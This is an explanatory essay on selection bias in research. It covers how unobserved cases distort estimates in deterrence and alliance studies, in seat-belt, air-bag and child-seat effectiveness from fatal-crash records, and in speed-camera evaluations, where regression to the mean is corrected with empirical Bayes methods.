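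In *Do Alliances Really Deter*, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) used ten-year observations, each recording whether a state formed an alliance in year five and how often conflict occurred before and after. They concluded that defensive alliances provoke conflict. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015) drew the lesson that governments should value alliances for something other than preventing war, such as geostrategic advantage. Comparing the years before and after an alliance removes any cause of conflict that stays constant over the decade, but not a danger that was already growing when the government signed. If leaders sign pacts because they see trouble coming, conflict may rise afterward even though the pact prevented some of it.

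*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* reanalyzes the data from both sides of this dispute. It uses a formal model to identify where an alliance could provoke and where it could deter, and finds that both sides had included cases where it could do neither. In the remaining cases, the evidence suggests that alliances provoke only when the states involved have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they have such a history. This fits the table above, because where there was no quarrel, there was almost no conflict for a pact to prevent, so any effect it had could only be harmful.

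Samples that include quiet years, unlike lists of crises, can also test Fearon's prediction that signs of a defender's resolve make challenges rarer but the remaining crises more dangerous. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* sorts alliances by how far outsiders could expect the partners to honor their commitments. Unreliable alliances were the most likely to become targets of disputes, but their disputes were the least likely to escalate, so a researcher who looked only at escalation would conclude that unreliable alliances are the safest.

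### Modeling entry and outcome together

A selection model is a statistical model that jointly estimates how cases enter the data and how they turn out. The economist James Heckman developed the standard one in the 1970s for problems such as women's wages, which a survey can record only for women who have jobs. Miller's *You Don’t Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* describes how the model spread through conflict research in the late 1990s and early 2000s because it let researchers study a conflict's start and severity together.

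For crises, the model has one equation for entry and one for outcome:

$$y_1^* = X_1\beta_1 + \varepsilon_1 \qquad\qquad y_2^* = X_2\beta_2 + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $y_1^*$ is the propensity for a situation to become a crisis, and a crisis occurs when $y_1^*$ is above zero. The variable $y_2^*$ is the propensity for the crisis to end in attack, and the researcher learns whether it was above zero only if there was a crisis. The $X$'s are measured factors such as alliances and troop numbers, and the $\beta$'s are their effects. The $\varepsilon$'s are errors, which represent all the unmeasured factors. The model assumes that the errors are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have correlation $\rho$.

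The correlation $\rho$ is where the selection enters. A positive $\rho$ means that unmeasured factors that make a crisis more likely also make an attack more likely. The challenger's motivation is an obvious candidate. Among the cases that became crises, the average propensity to attack is

$$E[y_2^* \mid \text{crisis}] = X_2\beta_2 + \rho\,\lambda(X_1\beta_1), \qquad \lambda(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

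where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal probability. The function $\lambda$ is large when crises are rare, because then only cases with unusually high unmeasured motivation get through. Suppose half of all situations become crises without an alliance and 16 percent do with one, and let $\rho$ be 0.5. The extra term is 0.40 without the alliance and 0.76 with it. If the alliance really lowers the propensity to attack by 0.20, the crises on record will show it 0.16 higher. When $\rho$ is zero the extra term vanishes, and the researcher can study the crises alone.

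Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, explains that if entry into a sample is correlated with the outcome, the estimated effects are wrong even for that sample. Researchers therefore can't fix this problem by saying, as they often do, that their results hold only "conditional on this sample". That caveat is fair when the sample depends on an explanatory variable. For example, a sound drug trial on men gives the right answer about men.

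Estimating $\rho$ reliably requires a variable that affects entry but has no direct effect on the outcome. Statisticians call this requirement an exclusion restriction because the variable is left out of the outcome equation. Such a variable moves some cases in or out of the sample for reasons unrelated to how they would end, so the researcher can see how the mix of outcomes changes as entry gets easier or harder.

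Without a factor that appears only in the selection equation, the same factors appear in both equations, and the model has to separate their direct effects from $\lambda$, which is a function of those same factors. It can do so only through the curve in $\lambda$, which is slight. Between $z = -1$ and $z = 0$, $\lambda$ falls from 1.53 to 0.80. Halfway, it is 1.14, where a straight line would give 1.16. The estimate of selection then depends on that small bend, whose shape comes from the assumption that the errors are normal. If the only measured factor is whether there is an alliance, there is no curve to use, and many combinations of effect and correlation fit equally well.

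In deterrence research, good exclusions are very hard to find. Distance makes states less likely to quarrel, but it also makes attacking harder, so it affects both decisions. Trade has a similar problem. More generally, a challenger deciding whether to attack still knows everything it knew when it decided to make the threat. Sartori (2003) points out in *An Estimator for Some Binary-Outcome Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions* that in game-theoretic models the same factors naturally influence every decision. She warns against adding a variable to the entry equation without a theoretical reason just to make the estimate look better supported.

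Sartori's alternative is an estimator for yes-or-no outcomes that needs no such variable. It assumes that the error is the same in both equations, so any unmeasured push toward crisis is an equally strong push toward attack. The probability of an attack is then the smaller of the two equations' probabilities. The assumption is reasonable when one actor makes both decisions, for similar motives and within a short time. It is less reasonable when something unexpected happens during the crisis, such as a change of government or a speech by the defender. The estimator replaces an assumption about the shape of the errors with an assumption that $\rho$ equals 1, and a researcher has to judge which is closer to the truth in each case.

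Researchers can also assume less and accept a less precise answer. In *Selection Without Exclusion*, Honoré and Hu (2020) drop the assumption that the errors are normally distributed but keep the rest of the model and the assumption that the errors are independent of the measured factors. Without an exclusion restriction, the data are then consistent with more than one value of each effect, so they compute the full set of possible values. They find that the remaining assumptions can make this set much smaller than earlier bounds did.

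William Reed's *A Unified Statistical Model of Conflict Onset and Escalation* (2000) is the best-known application to war. Reed used one model to estimate both whether a pair of states got into a dispute and whether the dispute escalated. Pairs of democracies had fewer disputes, but after accounting for selection, he found no clear sign that their disputes were less likely to escalate. If that is right, most of the peace between democracies comes from having fewer disputes, and a researcher who studied only disputes would miss it.

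Reed's model treats the pair as one actor that decides first to enter a dispute and then to escalate it. It also assumes that the two steps happen in that order. *Restless Dyads* (Gökçe 2012) found that about 40 percent of disputes between 1993 and 2001 began with the use of force, so they had no earlier, peaceful stage from which to escalate. Dropping those disputes changed the results of Heckman's model. Results also depend on how escalation is defined. *Unpacking Escalation* (2011) compares several measures and finds few relationships that hold across them, although the influence of disputed territory is an exception.

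### Building the statistics from the game

In Heckman's entry equation, each factor pushes a state toward or away from a crisis by a fixed amount. But for a challenger that thinks ahead, how much the prospect of war matters depends on how likely the defender is to fight, so the effect of one factor depends on all the others. Signorino and Tarar therefore used the game they thought the states were playing as their statistical model.

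The game has two moves. The attacker either attacks the protégé or leaves the status quo (SQ) in place. If it attacks, the defender either fights, which means war, or gives way, which they call capitulation (Cap). Each state's payoffs have a part that everyone can see and a private part that the other state and the researcher know only as a probability distribution. With the variance of the private part set to 1, the probability that the defender fights is

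$$p_d = \Phi\!\left(\frac{U_d(\text{War}) - U_d(\text{Cap})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

and the probability that the attacker attacks is

$$p_a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{p_d\,U_a(\text{War}) + (1-p_d)\,U_a(\text{Cap}) - U_a(\text{SQ})}{\sqrt{p_d^2 + (1-p_d)^2 + 1}}\right)$$

The second formula contains $p_d$ because the attacker has to guess what the defender will do. A factor that matters only to the defender, such as whether it is a democracy, can still affect the attacker's decision through that guess.

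Signorino and Tarar fitted the model to the same 58 crises from 1885 to 1983 that Fearon had used, 24 of which ended in attack. The model correctly classified 96.5 percent of the attackers' decisions and 93.1 percent of the outcomes. Always guessing "no attack" would have been right for about 59 percent of the attackers. The model's fit is less impressive than it sounds because it has 21 estimated coefficients for 58 cases, and Signorino and Tarar had dropped the variables that were not statistically significant.

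They also ran a harder test, in which they left out particular crises, re-estimated the model and predicted the missing cases. In June 1937 Soviet troops seized islands in a branch of the Amur River, on the border of the Japanese puppet state of Manchukuo. Japan matched the Soviet forces there, and the Soviets withdrew. A year later Soviet troops occupied Changkufeng, a hill on the disputed border between the Soviet Union, Korea and Manchukuo. Japan, by then fighting in China, sent 10,000 men against 20,000, and the two sides fought. Apart from the local balance of forces, almost every variable had the same value in both crises. The model predicted that deterrence would succeed in the first and put the probability of war in the second at 0.97. This is good evidence that local forces matter, though the researchers chose these crises to illustrate their model.

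The researchers found that the same change can make war more likely in one situation and less likely in another. They calculated probabilities for three hypothetical crises, which differ mainly in the strength of the forces on the defender's side, though arms transfers and trade with the protégé also rise.

| Defender's side has | Attacker deterred | Defender gives way | War | War if the defender also has nuclear weapons |
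|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the attacker's forces | 0% | 98% | 2% | 99% |
| Three-quarters | 0% | 4% | 96% | 76% |
| One and a quarter times | 76% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

A very weak defender gives way, so there is no war. A defender with more troops is willing to fight but not yet strong enough to deter an attack, so war is almost certain. The attacker is deterred only when the defender has still more troops. Nuclear weapons raise the risk of war in the first row and lower it in the other two. A standard probit model assumes that each factor always changes the risk in the same direction, so it would average these effects and might show no effect.

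That may be partly why researchers have disagreed so much about nuclear weapons in these crises. In 1988, Huth used an ordinary model and found that the weapons had no effect on deterrence. Fearon found that nuclear defenders succeeded more often, but attributed this to where challengers chose to probe. Signorino and Tarar found that the weapons themselves were decisive in some cases. Their model implies that without nuclear weapons the United States would almost certainly have surrendered Berlin in 1948, when the Soviets had ten times as many troops in position. All three analyses use much the same crises, so the disagreement comes from their assumptions.

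Their model also has a clear flaw, which they acknowledge. It begins after the threats and counterthreats, so it leaves out the decision to start a crisis. In the third row of the table, the attacker does not attack 76 percent of the time. If the defender and protégé also have an alliance, the model predicts war with near certainty. Fearon's selection effect is a likelier explanation for this than the treaty itself. Modeling the earlier decisions as well would require many more cases, because the full game has many more possible outcomes.

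Signorino used simulated data to test whether leaving out strategy matters more than leaving out correlated errors. The simulated states thought ahead and had correlated private information. He generated 500 samples of 2,000 cases for each setting and analyzed them with each of the simpler models. Ignoring strategy usually distorted the results more than ignoring the correlation. The exception was when states knew almost nothing about each other's preferences. The standard selection model, which ignores strategy, then did better. The simulated states played the kind of game Signorino's method assumes, which somewhat favored his method.

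In these simulations, the more the states knew about each other, the further the standard model's estimate of $\rho$ fell below the true value. Well-informed challengers are also the most likely to stay out of crises they expect to lose. A researcher who uses the model and finds a $\rho$ near zero may therefore conclude that selection is harmless in the cases where it is strongest.

Signorino adds that the search for missing cases has no natural end. States decide whether to threaten before they decide whether to attack, and they make decisions about alliances and armaments even earlier. Each decision selects the states that face the next one. He does not think this makes statistics hopeless, since the bias from omitting a step depends on how strongly that step is correlated with the later ones.

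### Threats that never became sanctions

Economic sanctions have the same structure as military deterrence, and researchers studying them have been able to add one of the missing steps. A government first threatens to cut off trade or aid. If the target gives in, no sanction follows. A list of imposed sanctions therefore contains the targets that heard the threat and decided to endure the sanctions.

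In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and their colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 percent of 204 episodes. In most of those episodes, a government had imposed sanctions, not just threatened them. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets with sanctions, 40 concede at once, and 20 of the other 60 concede after sanctions begin. The success rate is 33 percent for imposed sanctions and 60 percent for threats. Both rates are correct, but only the second includes the 40 targets that conceded to the threat alone, where the policy worked best.

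The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi updated in 2014, include threats that never led to sanctions. They list 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. The older list has 204, but the newer one also includes many smaller trade disputes, so the difference does not show how many successful threats the older list missed. A target may give up a minor tariff more readily than a nuclear program, so a higher success rate in the larger data set could reflect easier demands.

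Researchers who add threats to the data must also decide whether to count bluffs. If a target ignores a threat and the sender does nothing, the case is missing from a list of sanctions but counts as a failure in a list of threats. If 20 more targets had ignored threats that were never carried out, the success rate in the example would be 50 percent instead of 60. The longer list still omits private threats that diplomats never disclosed and governments that changed course because they expected a threat.

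### Newer work on crises and near crises

Much recent research still starts with cases that have already passed the first selection. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) examines whether very large wars start out intense, last longer or escalate. Wars that occurred are the right cases for that question, but the results don't measure how well threats prevent wars.

The distinction matters more when researchers use past crises to give advice about deterrence. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) analyzed 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, written for a project supporting the US Strategic Command. They divided the opening of each crisis into the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response, and coded each as violent or nonviolent. They estimated the last two steps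 together in a bivariate probit, a version of the two equations above for yes-or-no outcomes. The model accounts for unmeasured factors that influence both the response and the counter-response, but not for whatever brought the states into the crisis.

The data confirmed 5 of their 18 hypotheses. Defenders were more likely to answer a nonviolent challenge without violence if the challenger had high military spending or many allies. States on either side were also more likely to answer a nonviolent act without violence if they had an ally with many other allies to look after. For challengers, a good human rights record also made a nonviolent reply more likely. The researchers point out that such interactions are difficult to find when the cases are spread over eight possible sequences of violent and nonviolent acts.

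Two results contradicted the researchers' hypotheses and led to a finding they call speculative. They had expected restraint by a state with much at stake to encourage restraint in return, but it did not. Instead, violence was more likely to be met with violence when the stakes were low. In 36 crises, states that perceived only a low threat experienced violence at all three steps, often in border clashes that neither side expected to reach its capital. The researchers suggest that states feel freer to hit back when there is no prospect of total war. They conclude that using violence to shock an opponent into backing down is unlikely to work in such disputes.

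Selection could also explain both patterns. A strong challenger can choose its opponents, and in several of the cases where both sides showed restraint, the United States was challenging Libya, Iraq or North Korea, which had good reasons not to shoot first. If challengers expect a state with everything at stake to strike back hard, they may avoid attacking it unless they have some private reason to think it will not. The high-stakes crises that begin with violence would then be the ones where retaliation was least likely from the start. Beardsley and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that challengers consider a defender's visible strength beforehand, but their sample excludes disputes that stopped short of a crisis, so they cannot test how much this selection affects their results.

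Jahanbani, James and colleagues start earlier, with near crises, only some of which became full crises. This is closer to the comparison that deterrence research needs, because the states in a near crisis at least have a quarrel. They found that many of the factors they tested did poorly as immediate causes of escalation, and they name four obstacles to this kind of analysis: there are few cases, good data are scarce, strategic situations often have no single predictable outcome, and both sides have an incentive to avoid the waste of a fight. If everyone can see a danger, the two governments can bargain with it in mind and settle. The near crises that escalate may then be the ones where somebody misjudged something that was hard to see at the time, and a later researcher is unlikely to have measured it.

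## Measuring a safety device from accident records

Road-safety researchers have the same problem as deterrence researchers, because a seat belt that saves a life can keep the crash out of the data. Crashes are easier to study than crises in one respect, because many involve two vehicles and a death in either one puts the crash in the data. Researchers can then see what happened to the people in the other vehicle, including those whose belts saved them.

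### How a saved life removes a crash

The main American source is the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects details of nearly every crash that kills someone. Fatal crashes are 0.5 percent of all reported crashes, and in almost 90 percent of them exactly one person dies. If that person had lived, FARS would have no record of the crash. Levitt and Porter (1999), in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*, showed that this omission makes seat belts look less effective than they are, and proposed a correction that needs no data beyond FARS.

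An invented example of 2,000 equally severe two-car crashes shows the problem and how to correct it. Each car carries only its driver. Driver A wears a belt in half of the crashes, and A's risk of dying is 20 percent without the belt and 10 percent with it. Driver B's risk is always 20 percent, and whether B dies does not depend on whether A does.

| | A has no belt | A wears a belt |
|---|---|---|
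| Both drivers die | 40 | 20 |
| Only A dies | 160 | 80 |
| Only B dies | 160 | 180 |
| Nobody dies, so no record | 640 | 720 |
| Recorded crashes | 360 | 280 |
| Share of recorded crashes in which A dies | 56% | 36% |
| Share of crashes fatal to B in which A also dies | 20% | 10% |

The belt halves A's risk of death, so it is 50 percent effective. In the recorded crashes, however, A's death rate falls from 55.6 to 35.7 percent, which makes the belt look only 36 percent effective. Belts save 100 lives in this example, but in 80 of those cases B also survives, so the crash is not recorded.

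Levitt and Porter correct for this by keeping only the crashes in which someone in the other vehicle died. Each column has 200 of these crashes, which would be on file whatever happened to A. A dies in 40 of the 200 without a belt and in 20 of the 200 with one, which gives the correct answer that belts reduce A's risk of death by 50 percent.

If $p_0$ is A's risk without a belt, $p_1$ the risk with one, and $q$ the risk to B, then

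$$\text{effectiveness in the record} = 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0} \times \frac{p_0 + q - p_0 q}{p_1 + q - p_1 q}$$

Without the last fraction, this expression would equal the true effectiveness. That fraction is above 1 whenever belts work, so the record understates their effectiveness. The error is largest when $q$ is small. If B never died, every driver A on file would be dead, and belts would look useless. The same pattern appears in FARS data. When only one person is involved in a crash, that person's death rate is 100 percent because FARS includes only fatal crashes. The rate is 54 percent with two people and 27 percent with five. Among people in crashes that killed someone in a different vehicle, it is about 7 percent, however many people were involved.

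As long as belted and unbelted drivers have the same kinds of crashes, the missing cases can shrink the estimate but cannot reverse its sign. If A wears a belt, there are fewer recorded crashes in which A dies and more in which only B dies, so A's recorded death rate must fall. The security guarantee discussed earlier could look harmful because it removed crises that would have ended peacefully, whereas a seat belt does not remove the corresponding cases, the crashes in which only the other driver dies.

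### What the repair assumes

Real crashes vary in severity, and FARS does not measure severity directly. Levitt and Porter therefore write the outcome for person $j$ as

$$y_j = \alpha + \beta s_j + \gamma_x' x_j + \gamma_h h_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 if the person dies, $s_j$ is 1 if the person wears a belt, and $x_j$ represents the measured factors, such as age and vehicle type. Two terms represent the unmeasured factors. The severity $h_j$ covers those determined only by the crash, such as the angle of impact or the distance to a hospital. The remainder $\varepsilon_j$ covers those that someone could in principle have known before the trip, such as the driver's heart condition or a defect in the steering column. The effectiveness of belts is $r = -\beta/p_0$, the share of deaths without belts that belts would prevent.

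One assumption concerns the link between person $j$ and person $k$ in the other vehicle:

$$\varepsilon_j \perp \varepsilon_k \mid s_j, s_k, x_j, x_k, h_j, h_k$$

The sign $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Once we know who wore a belt, the measured facts and how severe the crash was for each person, knowing whether $k$ died doesn't help predict whether $j$ will die. This condition allows a good deal of non-random mixing on the roads. For example, drunk drivers may be especially likely to hit sober ones.

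The other assumption concerns severity:

$$h_j \perp s_j \mid x_j,\; y_k = 1$$

This method uses only crashes that killed someone in the other vehicle, and it assumes that belted and unbelted people with the same measured characteristics were in equally severe crashes. That assumption would be implausible for the full file of fatal crashes, because it takes a more severe crash to kill someone wearing a belt. It is more plausible in the restricted sample, because a person's own death doesn't determine whether their crash is included.

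The estimate could overstate the effect of belts if cautious people both buckle up and drive slowly, because it would include the benefit of their caution. Belts may also make people feel safe enough to drive faster, which economists call the Peltzman effect, and the estimate could then understate the protection belts give. Extra crashes caused by this faster driving would not bias an estimate of what a belt does once a crash has happened, but a government considering a belt law would want to count them. Levitt and Porter adjust for age, sex, driving record, vehicle weight, time of day, speed limit and other measured factors, hoping these capture most of the difference in caution. To interpret the result as the effect of belts, they must also assume that belt use is unrelated to the unmeasured personal and vehicle factors in $\varepsilon_j$.

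### Belts look better and air bags hardly change

Levitt and Porter used FARS crashes from 1994 to 1997. They limited the sample to front-seat occupants of fairly new cars, vans, utility vehicles and small trucks in two-vehicle crashes, about 40,000 people. Requiring a death in the other vehicle cut the sample to about 20,000 and lowered the share of occupants who died from 39 to 9 percent. The table gives the estimated percentage reduction in deaths after adjusting for the measured variables.

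| Vehicle and impact | Belts, all fatal crashes | Belts, death in other vehicle | Air bags, all fatal crashes | Air bags, death in other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, direct frontal | 33 | 50 | 18 | 16 |
| Car, partial frontal | 28 | 59 | 13 | 6 |
| Car, non-frontal | 21 | 70 | −1 | −16 |
| Larger vehicle, direct frontal | 51 | 64 | 13 | 17 |
| Larger vehicle, partial frontal | 52 | 71 | 18 | 13 |
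| Larger vehicle, non-frontal | 48 | 76 | 13 | −15 |

The usual estimate for seat belts at the time was 45 to 50 percent. The corrected estimates range from 50 to 76 percent. In cars, the correction raises the estimate by half for direct frontal crashes and more than triples it for non-frontal ones. The corrected estimate for air bags is 16 to 17 percent in direct frontal crashes. The crashes missing from the data should have hidden a few points of the air bags' benefit too, but the correction slightly lowered the estimate for cars. With standard errors of 2 and 4 points, that drop could easily be chance. The air bag estimates for non-frontal crashes are negative, but too imprecise to show that air bags do harm there.

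In a robustness check that bears directly on the severity assumption, Levitt and Porter compared people in the same vehicle, who were necessarily in the same crash. For frontal and partly frontal impacts, the estimated benefit of belts fell from between 50 and 71 percent to between 35 and 57 percent. Over 70 percent of the vehicles had only one occupant in the sample and so contributed nothing to this comparison, which left standard errors of 10 to 18 points. The check does not overturn the main result, but it gives reason to suspect that some of the measured benefit of belts comes from the caution of people who wear them.

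The records also have faults. Belt use was missing for 8 percent of people, though counting all of them as belted, or all as unbelted, made little difference. Survivors may also have falsely told police that they were wearing belts, which would make belts seem more effective than they are. Police reports often omitted air bags even in models that had them as standard equipment. Levitt and Porter therefore assumed that a seat had an air bag if more than 10 percent of reports for that make, model, year and seating position mentioned one.

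The number of lives a device saved follows from its estimated effectiveness and the number of people who died while using it. If belts reduce the risk of death by a fraction $r$, and $D_S$ people died while wearing them, then belts saved $D_S \times r/(1-r)$ people. With $r = 0.6$, belts save three people for every two who die wearing them. Levitt and Porter used this method to calculate that belts saved slightly more than 15,000 front-seat occupants in 1997 and air bags saved 623.

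### Why air bags had looked twice as good

Many earlier researchers had avoided the problem of missing crashes by counting only deaths, which are all in FARS. Since air bags of that period protected people only in frontal crashes, researchers could use deaths in other crashes as a baseline. If cars without air bags had 100 frontal deaths for every 100 non-frontal ones, and cars with air bags had 70, they concluded that air bags prevented 30 percent of frontal deaths. Levitt and Porter call this a double-pair comparison. NHTSA had used one to get an estimate of 31 percent for direct frontal crashes. The method gave 42 percent on Levitt and Porter's data, compared with 16 or 17 percent from their restricted sample.

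The number of frontal deaths depends on how often people crash head-on as well as on how often they survive. Careful drivers are more likely to be hit than to hit someone else, so fewer of their crashes are frontal. They were also more likely to have air bags. Among drivers in fatal two-vehicle crashes, those with air bags were 19 percent less likely to be reported by police as drinking, 12 percent less likely to be men, and 13 percent less likely to be under 25.

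Suppose air bags did nothing, but drivers who had them were in 25 percent fewer frontal crashes per non-frontal crash. The method would give an estimate of 25 percent effectiveness. If air bags prevented 16 percent of frontal deaths, the estimate would be 37 percent, because $1 - 0.75 \times 0.84 = 0.37$.

Levitt and Porter tested the method by applying its ratio of frontal to non-frontal crashes to driver characteristics that are not safety devices. The ratio was 72 percent lower for sober drivers than for drinking drivers, so the method would rate sobriety as far better protection against frontal impact than any air bag. It would also rate being a woman as 28 percent effective.

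This may not account for the whole gap. A true effect of 16 percent would appear as 42 percent only if drivers with air bags had about 31 percent fewer frontal crashes for each non-frontal one, and their measured differences from other drivers look too small for that. Levitt and Porter think the two groups also differed in ways that FARS does not record. If air bags raised deaths in non-frontal crashes, as the imprecise estimates suggest, that would also explain part of the gap, because it would increase the number of deaths against which frontal deaths are compared.

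### The estimate belongs to severe crashes

Requiring a death in the other vehicle makes the comparison fair, but it also selects severe crashes. Levitt and Porter warn that seat belts may work differently in other crashes. In the mildest crashes, nobody would die even without a belt, and a belt may not help if a convertible goes off a cliff.

An extension of the earlier example shows how much this could matter. It includes 1,000 of the severe crashes and 20,000 milder ones, in which driver A's risk of death is 1 percent without a belt and 0.2 percent with one, and driver B's is 1 percent. If no driver A wore a belt, 200 would die in severe crashes and 200 in milder ones. If they all did, 100 and 40 would die, so belts are 65 percent effective overall. A sample restricted to crashes in which B dies would contain 200 severe crashes and 200 milder ones. In that sample, A would die 42 times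 without belts and about 20 times with them, so the estimated effectiveness is 51 percent. Milder crashes account for half of all deaths among unbelted A drivers, but only 2 of the 42 in the restricted sample. The estimate is right for the sampled crashes but 14 points too low for all crashes. It would be too high if belts worked less well in milder crashes than in severe ones.

The estimate excludes all single-vehicle crashes, such as those in which a car hits a tree. The figure of 15,000 lives saved depends on belts working about as well in those crashes as in the ones Levitt and Porter could use.

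### Child seats and their defenders

Levitt (2005), in *Evidence that Seat Belts are as Effective as Child Safety Seats*, later applied the same restriction to data on 37,635 children aged two to six in FARS crashes between 1975 and 2003. In the raw data, 29 percent of unrestrained children died, compared with 18 percent in child seats, 19 percent in lap-and-shoulder belts and 17 percent in lap belts. Keeping only two-car crashes with a death in the other vehicle left 12,548 children. The estimated reduction in the risk of death from being restrained rose from a little over a third to between 44 and 67 percent, depending on the restraint and the adjustments, but child seats still did no better than belts.

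NHTSA researchers had studied child seats with another kind of double-pair comparison, which compares children's deaths with drivers' deaths. If 100 drivers and 60 unrestrained children die in one set of crashes, and 100 drivers and 30 restrained children die in another, the restraint appears to be 50 percent effective. This method also uses only deaths, so it loses no crashes, and it compares people in the same vehicle. It assumes that drivers in the two sets were equally likely to survive, so the researchers took the driver's own belt use into account. They found child seats 47 to 59 percent effective for children aged one to four. Levitt's corrected figures are similar, and since the two methods can fail for different reasons, the agreement is good evidence that restraints prevent roughly half of these deaths. The NHTSA studies had also found belts somewhat less effective than child seats,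 but when Levitt repeated their calculations, the margins of error were too wide to show whether the two differed.

Elliott, Durbin and Winston (2009) make the critics' case in *A propensity score approach to estimating child restraint effectiveness in preventing mortality*. They point out that using data from fatal crashes alone biases any comparison of restraints toward no difference, because children saved by the better restraint are missing from the data. They also warn that the error could run in the other direction if parents who choose a particular restraint tend to have more survivable crashes. They estimate that child seats reduce the risk of death by 17 percent relative to seat belts.

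Levitt answers the objection about missing children by restricting his sample, but the restricted sample is too small to rule out the critics' figure of a 17 percent lower risk of death in child seats than in belts. About 10 percent of the unrestrained children in it died, and belts lowered the risk by about 5 percentage points, to 4.5 percent. A 17 percent reduction from there would be only 0.8 points. The standard error on each of Levitt's estimates is 0.7 points, so his data fit that reduction almost as well as they fit no difference between child seats and belts.

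Jones and Ziebarth (2014), in *Successful Scientific Replication and Extension of Levitt (2008)*, rebuilt the data from Levitt's descriptions and got nearly the same numbers. Adding crashes from 2004 to 2011 didn't change the comparison between child seats and seat belts, but both seemed to have become more effective compared with no restraint. Jones and Ziebarth suspect that the comparison group had changed. The share of children in the file who were unrestrained fell from almost all in 1980 to less than 20 percent by 2010. The drivers who still left children unrestrained were increasingly likely to be young, to have been drinking and to be unbelted themselves. If they also had worse crashes, restraints would seem to become more effective even with unchanged equipment. Limiting the sample to crashes with a death in the other vehicle does not remove that problem.

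Another way to avoid the fatal-crash filter is to use data that include survivable crashes. Doyle and Levitt, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Child Safety Seats and Seat Belts*, analyzed three large samples of police-reported crashes. They found no apparent difference between child seats and lap-and-shoulder belts in the two most serious categories of injury, but children in child seats had 25 percent fewer of the least serious injuries. Police samples are also filtered, because people are less likely to report a minor crash in which nobody was hurt.

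The restriction has also produced an estimate that is probably too high. Anderson and Sandholt (2016), in *Booster Seats and Traffic Fatalities among Children*, used FARS data from 2008 to 2014, the first years in which FARS recorded booster seats separately from other child seats. Among all 10,845 children aged two to eight, boosters appeared to be the least effective restraint, reducing deaths by 33 percent compared with 56 percent for belts alone. In the restricted sample of 2,752, boosters appeared to be the best restraint for children aged six to eight, and Anderson and Sandholt conclude that they are over 30 percent more effective than belts for this age group.

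Missing crashes alone cannot explain that reversal, because they shrink differences between restraints without changing their order. The children or their crashes must also differ in some other way. The corrected result also depends on very few deaths. Before adjustment, boosters lower the death rate of six- to eight-year-olds in the restricted sample by 11.1 points, from 11.1 percent, so none of those in boosters died. The full file had 427 children of that age in boosters. If about a quarter of them remained, as with the other children, the restricted sample would include some 115. If they died at the 1.8 percent rate of children in ordinary belts, we would expect two deaths, with a one-in-eight chance of none.

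### Places chosen after a bad year

Fatal-crash records make a good device look less effective than it is, but records from places that received a safety measure because they had many accidents usually make it look more effective.

If 1,000 identical road junctions average five crashes a year, chance alone will give about 36 of them exactly nine crashes in a particular year. Suppose an engineer puts warning signs at those 36, and the signs have no effect. Those junctions will still average about five crashes the next year, a fall of 44 percent. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be closer to average the next time, even without any intervention. It affects anything chosen for a bad score, including test prompts that an AI company selects because its model failed them.

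Speed cameras are a useful case for studying this bias because British officials chose sites by their accident counts. Under the guidelines, a site was supposed to have had at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometer in the previous three years, and at least eight collisions causing any injury. Three years of data are better than one, but a rule that selects high counts will still include some ordinary sites whose counts were high by chance. Transport Scotland acknowledged that its annual comparisons for more than 400 camera sites did not adjust for this or for the general trend in accidents, so they did not reliably estimate the cameras' effect.

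The simplest remedy is to put signs at half of the 36 junctions, chosen at random, and compare them with the other half. Both halves would fall to five crashes, so the estimated effect would correctly be zero. Officials rarely leave half of their worst sites untreated, so researchers usually have to estimate what would have happened without the signs.

### Correcting a count for luck

The standard tool is the empirical Bayes method, which combines a site's own record with what is normal for sites of its kind. Let $X$ be the number of crashes at the site before treatment, and $\mu$ the number that a statistical model predicts for a site with the same type of road and volume of traffic over the same period. The estimate of the site's underlying level is

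$$M = w\mu + (1-w)X, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + \mu/K}$$

The number $K$ describes how similar sites of the same kind are, and researchers estimate it from many other sites. If the sites are identical, $K$ is infinite and $w$ is 1, so the site's own count does not affect the estimate. For the junctions with nine crashes, the formula correctly gives five. If the sites differ widely, $K$ is small and a high count is more likely to reflect real danger, so the formula gives the count most of the weight.

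Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, use a model in which $K$ is 1.9 for ordinary main roads with a 30 mph limit. Suppose the model predicts 10 injury crashes in three years and the site had 16. Then $w$ is 0.16 and the estimate is 15, so we should expect a fall of about 6 percent without a camera. For fatal and serious crashes, which are rarer, suppose the model predicts 2, the site had 4 and $K$ is the same. Then $w$ is 0.49 and the estimate is 3, a fall of 24 percent. Chance has a proportionally larger effect on small counts, so the correction tends to matter most for the severe events that people most want to prevent.

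Mountain and colleagues applied the method to 62 fixed cameras on British roads with 30 mph limits, counting crashes within 500 meters of each. They then adjusted the estimate for the national trend and for changes in traffic at each site.

| Estimated fall in crashes | All injury crashes | Fatal and serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 26% | 34% |
| After allowing for national trend | 30% | 29% |
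| After also allowing for regression to the mean | 25% | 11% |

The two corrections nearly cancel each other out for all injury crashes, but they remove about two-thirds of the apparent benefit for fatal and serious crashes. The 95 percent interval around the remaining 11 percent fall runs from a 26 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, so the data are compatible with a sizable benefit or none. Mountain and colleagues also calculated that 5 percentage points of the 25 percent fall in injury crashes came from less traffic passing the camera, as drivers used other roads. Some of those crashes may have happened elsewhere.

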